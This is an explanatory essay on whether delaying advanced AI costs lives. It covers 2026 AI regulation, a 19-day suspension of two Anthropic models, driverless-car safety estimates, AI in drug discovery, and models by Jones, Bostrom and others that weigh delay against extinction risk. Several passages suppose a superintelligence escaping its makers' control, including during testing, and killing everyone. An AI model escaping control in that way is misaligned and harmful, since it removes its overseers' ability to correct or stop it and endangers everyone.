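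The third kind of rule applies to AI in a product that already has a regulator, such as a medicine or a car. The people who might die waiting for a product are easiest to identify here. But most of these rules are older than modern AI and would remain in place even if every law on AI models were repealed.

### What the laws of 2026 can delay

The main American state laws on advanced AI regulate companies without requiring them to get permission for each model. The table compares these laws with the European Union's AI Act and drug approval. The last column gives an estimate of the delay each rule could cause.

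| Rule | Main requirement | Must anyone approve the product first? | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days | No | Close to none |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | No | Close to none |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | No | Close to none |
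| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks; report incidents | No | Days to weeks |
| EU AI Act, AI in products such as medical devices | Pass an assessment before sale, often by an outside body | Often | Months |
| FDA approval of a new drug | Prove safety and efficacy in trials | Yes | Ten to twelve months of review, after years of trials |

A company can write a safety framework while it trains a model, and an annual audit does not stop it from releasing the model. These laws could still delay a company that discovered a danger while preparing its documents, but that delay would have a purpose. In Europe, officials can order a dangerous model off the market, and a company unsure of the rules may choose to launch there late. Other European laws can also delay launches. Apple brought its AI features to iPhones in the EU about five months later than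 in the United States, and blamed a competition law.

American federal policy is harder to classify. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order President Trump signed in June, set up a voluntary scheme in which a company can give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. Sriram Krishnan, an outgoing White House adviser, also ruled out formal licences in PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

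The scheme may be less voluntary than it looks. In CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (July 2026), two people familiar with the matter said officials were deciding which companies could use the newest models. One said future releases to partners would need explicit approval. A White House official replied that companies alone decide the timing and scope of a release.

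The administration finished its testing framework in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework was still secret by October, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as a licensing system in practice. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the plan would exempt cheaper models that anyone can download.

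A secret standard can cause more delay than a strict public one, because a company cannot prepare the right evidence in advance. Outsiders also cannot tell whether officials held a model back for a good reason. The 1938 drug law at least gave the FDA a public deadline.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the American government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, citing national security. The ban included the company's foreign employees, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check every user's nationality at once, so it shut the models off for everyone. It restored access on 1 July, 19 days later.

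This delay easily passes two of the six tests. The models were ready, because people were already using them, and the government clearly caused the interruption. The other four tests give very little basis for calculating a death toll. No trial has measured how many deaths a general-purpose model prevents. The models were new, so few hospitals or laboratories can have come to depend on them. Users could turn to older Claude models or to competitors. The government published no estimate of the harm it hoped to prevent, such as attacks on computer systems, and people who defend those systems also lost access to the models.

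The suspension therefore probably killed few people, if any. A much longer suspension could do more harm, particularly if it blocked a model that could do something useful that older ones could not.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a better test because researchers can count crashes. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, of the research organisation RAND, published *The Enemy of Good: Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*. They compared letting the public use the cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were nearly perfect. Their model covered 500 scenarios, which varied how quickly the cars spread and improved.

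In any year, the basic sum is:

*lives saved = road deaths × share of miles the cars drive × how much safer they are*

About 35,200 Americans died on the roads in the year RAND used as an illustration. If driverless cars drove a tenth of all miles and were 10 percent safer than human drivers, they would save about 350 lives a year. But Kalra and Groves found that allowing the cars once they were 10 percent safer could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes their finding that, in the long run, this policy saved more lives in every scenario than waiting for cars that were 75 or 90 percent safer, often by more than half a million.

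A simplified version shows where such large numbers come from. Suppose that once the cars are on sale, their share of miles driven grows by 3 percentage points a year. Suppose also that they start out 10 percent safer than human drivers and gain 4 points a year until they are 90 percent safer.

| Policy | Lives saved in 30 years |
|---|---|
| Allow the cars now | 386,000 |
| Allow the cars now, but they never improve | 49,000 |
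| Wait until they are 75 percent safer, with testing improving them just as fast | 99,000 |
| Wait until they are 75 percent safer, with testing improving them half as fast | 0 (still waiting) |

The small safety advantage at the start accounts for only about an eighth of the lives in the first row. Most of the benefit comes from letting the cars spread early and improve. The case for early release is therefore much weaker for a technology that doesn't improve with use, such as a drug, whose chemistry stays the same however many patients take it.

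Early release could also backfire. In Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, Groves warned that if deaths shocked an unprepared public, the technology might be "put on ice for 20 years". In the simplified version, a 20-year halt after the third year would cut the lives saved to about 28,000, fewer than if the government had waited. Early release would still save more lives on average unless the chance of such a halt were above about 80 percent.

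In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and California suspended Cruise's permits. General Motors gave up on driverless taxis a year later. The accident did not stop the technology, since Waymo, Google's sister company, kept operating in the same city.

By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver. Waymo reports about 90 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and about 80 percent fewer that caused any injury. On serious injuries, the cars had therefore passed the 75 percent mark in RAND's stricter policy. The figures come from a few mostly warm cities, so they may overstate how well the cars would do on icy roads.

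Even 127 million miles is too few to measure the rate of fatal accidents. American drivers have about 1.2 of them per 100 million miles. A company's cars would have to drive about 250 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95 percent confidence that they were no more deadly than human drivers, and about a billion to show that they were 75 percent less deadly. A regulator that required proof of fewer deaths before release would be asking for evidence that only a large release could provide. Injuries are more common, so they are a more practical standard.

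Driverless cars have saved few lives so far because there are few of them. In the summer of 2025, Waymo's cars were covering about 125 million miles a year. If they prevent 90 percent of deaths, stopping them for a year would have led directly to only one or two more deaths. More deaths would come later if the stop delayed the technology's whole spread. If the same cars drove a tenth of all American miles, they would save about 3,500 people a year.

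Regulation explains only part of the wait for driverless taxis. California required permits, and in early 2026 New York's governor dropped a plan to allow the taxis outside New York City. But a 2017 Texas law let companies operate without a state permit, and people in Austin still couldn't hail a driverless taxi until late 2022. The companies needed most of those five years to make the cars work. Now that the cars have a good record, the case that caution causes deaths is much stronger in states that still forbid them.

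### Do patients wait for better models or for trials?

Defenders of faster AI often point to medicine, where software can already do some research quickly. A system called Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, identified a possible treatment for dry macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Blekhman reports in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that such systems do in hours what usually takes a team weeks or months. But a possible treatment still has to go through laboratory experiments and human trials.

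A drug from Insilico Medicine shows how long that can take. The company used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly lung disease, and had a candidate in about 18 months. The first volunteer took it in 2021. By mid-2025 the company had published encouraging results from a trial of 71 patients, but still needed larger trials.

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science*, which offers the best evidence on where research now gets stuck. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested ideas, according to Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. Codreanu and his colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to physical experiments and to checking results. Many of them work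 for Google, which sells AI and has a commercial interest in showing its benefits.

Google's rival OpenAI has found a similar pattern in how scientists use ChatGPT. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports that more than half of the average scientist's research messages concerned reading and writing, and that 98 percent of the scientists surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Neither survey measured how soon a new medicine reaches patients.

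Delaying AI can delay new drugs even when trials are slow. If a better model would find a drug this year and a rule delays the model until next year, the drug may arrive a year late, however long its trials take. The delay does no harm only if the drug would have spent that year waiting for a trial anyway. The growing backlog suggests that such queues are common in laboratories, though the survey did not cover waiting for trials in patients.

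A better model could also shorten the queue by choosing better candidates. Suppose there is enough money and staff to test 100 new drugs a year in people. About 8 percent of drugs that enter human trials now reach the market, so patients would get about eight new drugs a year. If AI doubled the number of candidates, patients would still get eight, because there would be no money or staff to test the extra ones. But if it raised the success rate to 12 percent, they would get four more drugs a year with no extra trials.

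Delaying a model of the second kind could lead to many deaths if the four extra drugs treated deadly diseases. Nobody yet knows how much the next generation of models would raise the success rate, and finding out will take years of trials. For drugs that companies have already found, patients would gain more from measures that start trials sooner, such as the FDA's 2026 guidance on manufacturing data.

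## Does the argument hold when the feared harm cannot be reversed?

Merck withdrew Vioxx after a trial exposed its danger, and KwaZulu-Natal went back to spraying DDT when the replacement failed. Neither step brought back the dead, but both stopped the harm from growing. Some people fear that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could escape its makers' control and kill everyone, and that nobody would be able to stop it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think this is almost certain, called for a global ban on advanced AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

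### The value of waiting

Economists have studied irreversible decisions since the 1970s, mostly in connection with the natural environment. A government that floods a valley for a dam cannot get the valley back if it later proves valuable. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about such losses can reduce the net benefit of going ahead and justify some restriction. By building now, the government gives up the chance to learn more first. Economists call the value of keeping that chance quasi-option value, and Wesseler and Zilberman applied the same theory to Golden Rice.

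In an invented example, a new technology has a 90 percent chance of being good, in which case it saves 10,000 lives in its first year and 100,000 after that. It has a 10 percent chance of a hidden flaw, in which case it kills 50,000 people in its first year. If nobody can withdraw the technology, the flaw eventually kills 500,000.

| Choice | Lives saved if good | Lives saved if flawed | Expected lives saved |
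|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, and withdraw it after a year if flawed | 110,000 | −50,000 | 94,000 |
| Release now, with no way to withdraw it | 110,000 | −500,000 | 49,000 |
| Wait a year, learn whether it is flawed, then decide | 100,000 | 0 | 90,000 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then release with no way to withdraw it | 100,000 | −500,000 | 40,000 |

If a regulator can withdraw the technology, releasing it at once is slightly better than waiting. If the regulator cannot withdraw it, waiting saves 41,000 more lives on average, as long as the regulator learns something by waiting. Waiting without learning is the worst choice in the table.

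Deaths during the wait are also irreversible. OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes a similar point about climate change, where acting early can waste money that nobody can recover, but waiting allows permanent warming. The table already includes both the deaths from waiting and the deaths from the flaw. Waiting leads to an expected 9,000 deaths in the first year and is the better choice only because it avoids an expected 50,000 deaths from the flaw.

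How the learning happens also matters. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish information that arrives through time or separate research from information that comes only from going ahead. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether a field holds oil, which strengthens the case for some drilling, but it can drill a few exploratory wells without developing the whole field. Supporters of faster AI often argue that researchers can learn how to control a powerful system only by building one. If they are right, that is a reason to build and test it, but not necessarily to release it.

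### How much safety must a year's delay buy?

The same reasoning gives a break-even point for delaying AI by a year. Counting only people now alive, about 8.2 billion, a delay saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than:

*deaths caused by the delay ÷ people now alive*

The next table also gives the answer in life-years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts the average remaining life of people now alive at 40 years. The last column uses an assumed loss of 20 years for each person who dies because of the delay, since most people who die are older than average.

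| Deaths caused by a one-year delay | Required cut in extinction risk, counting lives | Required cut, counting life-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.012 percentage points | 0.006 points |
| 10 million | 0.12 points | 0.06 points |
| 62 million (every death in the world that year) | 0.76 points | 0.38 points |

One million is slightly fewer than the number of people who die on the world's roads each year, and 10 million is roughly the number who die of cancer. The last row assumes AI would have prevented every death. If AI also gave everyone the same very long life, the figure in life-years would return to about 0.76 points, because each person who died during the delay would lose as many years as each person killed by extinction.

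AI would take years to reach patients, but a delay could still lead to many deaths because, as with misoprostol, it can push back the whole course of adoption. A one-year delay would then lead to as many deaths as AI would prevent in a year once it was in full use.

These required cuts are small, but whether they are achievable depends on the initial risk. If AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, a delay that causes 10 million deaths must remove about an eightieth of that risk to be justified. If the chance is only 0.1 percent, even removing the risk entirely would not justify the delay. The calculation includes only extinction, so someone who also fears a permanent dictatorship run with AI would accept a longer delay.

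### Jones: how much risk is growth worth?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has compared the risk of extinction with the wealth and health that AI might bring. In the first model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI makes people 10 percent richer each year but brings a constant yearly risk of extinction. A society should keep using it as long as:

*yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth*

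Jones values a year of life for an average American at about $250,000, or six times annual consumption. With a 1 percent yearly risk, the expected loss is worth 6 percent of consumption, less than the 10 percent gain, so society should continue. With a 2 percent risk, the loss is 12 percent, more than the gain, so society should stop at once.

If the risk of extinction is 1 percent a year, how long society should keep using AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Under a common assumption, logarithmic utility, society should use AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer but carry a one in three chance of extinction. If extra money loses its value faster, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and the total risk has reached 4 percent.

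Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk at the start, and also allows for AI improving medicine. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth taking under this model.

| How quickly extra money loses its value | AI brings 10 percent growth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (close to logarithmic) | 35 percent | 57.2 percent |
| Faster | 4.9 percent | 29.0 percent |
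| Faster still | 1.9 percent | 26.5 percent |

In the two lower rows, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1 or 2.6 percent. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more, because they do not lose value the way extra money does. This supports the critics of delay on one important point, that the strongest reason to accept a risk from AI is that AI might prevent deaths.

But the model assumes that medical advances from AI would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. It also compares using AI only with never using it. A 29 percent risk could be better than giving up AI forever but much worse than waiting a few years for a 10 percent risk. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk can be lowered, and cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that delay can be best when the harm is hard to reverse.

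### Bostrom: when should superintelligence arrive?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did more than almost anyone to spread the idea that AI could destroy humanity. In his 2026 paper, he compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine improves greatly.

He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that if the launch succeeds, everyone will have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live another 1,400 years on average, instead of 40. Launching then increases average life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction is below 97 percent. If success adds only 20 years, the limit is 33 percent.

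In the more useful part of the paper, people can wait while researchers make AI safer. Each year of waiting lowers the risk by a fixed proportion, but some people die before they can benefit. The table shows selected optimal delays from the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Bostrom posted for discussion.

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5 percent risk now | 20 percent | 50 percent | 80 percent |
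|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1 percent | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10 percent | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50 percent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90 percent | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety research reduces it at a moderate pace. If the research achieves almost nothing, people die during the delay while the risk barely falls. If it works very quickly, a short delay is enough.

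These results are sensitive to how Bostrom values the future. For a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months. If people value each later year of life 3 percent less than the one before, the best delay rises to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good as life now, the best delay falls to zero.

The model also overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. To match an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom gives everyone a one in 40 chance of dying each year. That implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the 62 million implied by his own daily figure. Most people alive today will die decades from now. Using the actual death rate in Bostrom's formula lengthens the best delay in the eight-month case to about 11 years, or roughly ten after allowing for people getting older. Where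 safety research makes little or no progress, a lower death rate does not necessarily justify waiting, because waiting would still reduce the risk very little.

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady pace. He expects researchers to learn fastest just after they have built a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself and use it to help with their work. In his scenarios, the first 1.3 years of such study roughly halve the risk. If the system is five years away and the risk starts at 20 percent, the best pause after building it is less than four months, rising to 1.3 years if the risk starts at 50 percent. If developers could reach that stage sooner, it would often be worth doing so.

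Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": build the system quickly, then take time to study it before release. This advice assumes that most of the safety gains come late, which nobody has tested. If researchers could learn as much from today's weaker systems, there would be less reason to hurry towards the stronger one. The advice also assumes that building the system is much safer than releasing it. A superintelligence that could escape during testing would leave no safe period in which to study it.

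In a further version, researchers test the system as they improve it. Instead of fixing a launch date in advance, they launch if the tests go well and keep working if they don't. Testing shortens the average wait in some scenarios and lengthens it in others, but it always improves the expected result. This approach is close to what drug regulators do, and it works only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad test result.

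### Would a delay make AI safer?

A delay reduces the risk only if researchers use the time well and other developers wait too. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful companies or countries, or from civilian laboratories to armies. Companies might spend the time on paperwork that does nothing for safety. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance in a sudden and more dangerous jump when the pause ended.

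Suppose a company's system has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction and a year's pause would lower that to 9 percent. A less careful rival is working on a system with a 12 percent risk. If the rival launches first, the pause raises the risk by two points instead of lowering it by one. On these figures, the pause reduces the risk on average only if the rival has less than a one in three chance of launching first.

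Who pauses therefore matters as much as how long the pause lasts. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use up its lead on extra safety work, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months. A government moratorium can last longer, although foreign developers can carry on, and a Chinese company nearly matched the best American models in July 2026. An international ban could stop everyone if countries could verify each other's compliance. It would also be the hardest to end, and enforcing it could require dangerous surveillance powers.

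Supporters of delay can answer that these are reasons to design a pause well. Countries that do not trust each other could still agree to stop large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle. Bostrom himself raises this possibility. Competition also gives each developer a reason to take risks that are bad for everyone. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish actors would accept even more. If so, companies left to choose the launch date would probably launch too soon.

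Binder's model also includes other threats to humanity's survival, such as nuclear war, which the break-even table leaves out. People remain exposed to these threats while they wait for safer AI. If the threats carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, and superintelligence would remove them, a year's delay must lower the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points more to be worthwhile.

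Spending on safety research may provide some of the same safety as a delay without making patients wait. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that Americans in effect gave up about 4 percent of national income during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's income. In most of the scenarios Jones considered, that valuation justified spending at least 1 percent of national income a year on reducing the risk from AI. A government that wants a delay should therefore show that the delay would achieve something that more money for safety research could not.

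### Can anyone estimate the risk?

Regulators can estimate the harm from a new drug by testing it on thousands of people. No comparable evidence exists for human extinction, which has never happened. Jones calls the yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent in his first model "completely made up". With logarithmic utility, raising the risk from 1 to 2 percent changes the best policy from 40 years of AI to none. According to DT Next, Jones at first thought that the question of how much to spend on the danger was "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics".

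The break-even figures avoid part of this problem because they require estimating only how much a delay would change the risk, but that change is hard to measure too. Bostrom assumes that safety tests could identify a terrible system but usually could not distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. If a delay cut the risk by 0.76 percentage points, enough to outweigh every death in the world that year, these tests would not detect the change.

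The case for a pause depends on its lowering the risk by more than the break-even amount, and this uncertainty means that neither side can prove whether it would. Supporters can point out that the required cut is small and that a government can lift a pause if it learns that the danger was exaggerated. Opponents can reply that the deaths from delay are much more certain than the danger, and that a government could always find a reason to extend the pause.

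Both replies are reasonable, but they apply to different kinds of delay. The case for delay is strongest when researchers have a specific test to finish or a known fault to fix, because they can then say what they expect to learn and when. It is weakest for an open-ended pause with no research plan, which resembles the case in the bottom row of the first table.

### People who have not been born

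The break-even figures so far leave out future generations. Extinction would prevent every later life, while a one-year delay mainly harms people who are alive during it. If we also count the next 100 billion people (about 750 years of births at the current rate), a delay that caused 62 million deaths would need to cut the risk of extinction by only about 0.06 percentage points, instead of 0.76.

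Jones reached a seemingly opposite result. In his scenario where AI halves the death rate and brings infinite wealth, giving the future more weight raised the largest acceptable risk from about 30 percent to 91 percent. This is because he compared using AI with never using it, and never using it would deny every later generation longer lives. A one-year delay would take very little from later generations. They have a strong interest in a delay that makes AI safer, but also in that delay ending.

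Bostrom deliberately left future people out and said he might consider them in later work. In a 2003 paper, he had shown that even very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they reduced the risk of extinction. The change of emphasis dismayed Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that many people care about what happens after they die, and that nobody has asked them whether they accept the gamble. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

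Another critic, commenting on the online version, pointed out that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a small chance of immortality. In Bostrom's simplest model, a 3 percent chance of success would have been enough. Bostrom told a different commenter, who found the approach too narrow, that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, but that this view could be part of a more plausible one. Another reader defended the approach by citing a survey in which people, when asked in the simplest way, did not find extinction uniquely bad.

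Häggström also feared that policymakers would treat the paper as advice, although Bostrom says it does not support any particular policy. That fear has some basis, since Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, headed his summary in *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026) with the words "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

Governments do not have to decide how much future people matter before acting to prevent catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on this. They also warn that giving full weight to the distant future would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which a democratic government could not demand. That objection applies to delaying AI for many decades, during which billions of people would die without the treatments it might have brought,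 but it applies much less to a delay of a few months to finish a safety test.
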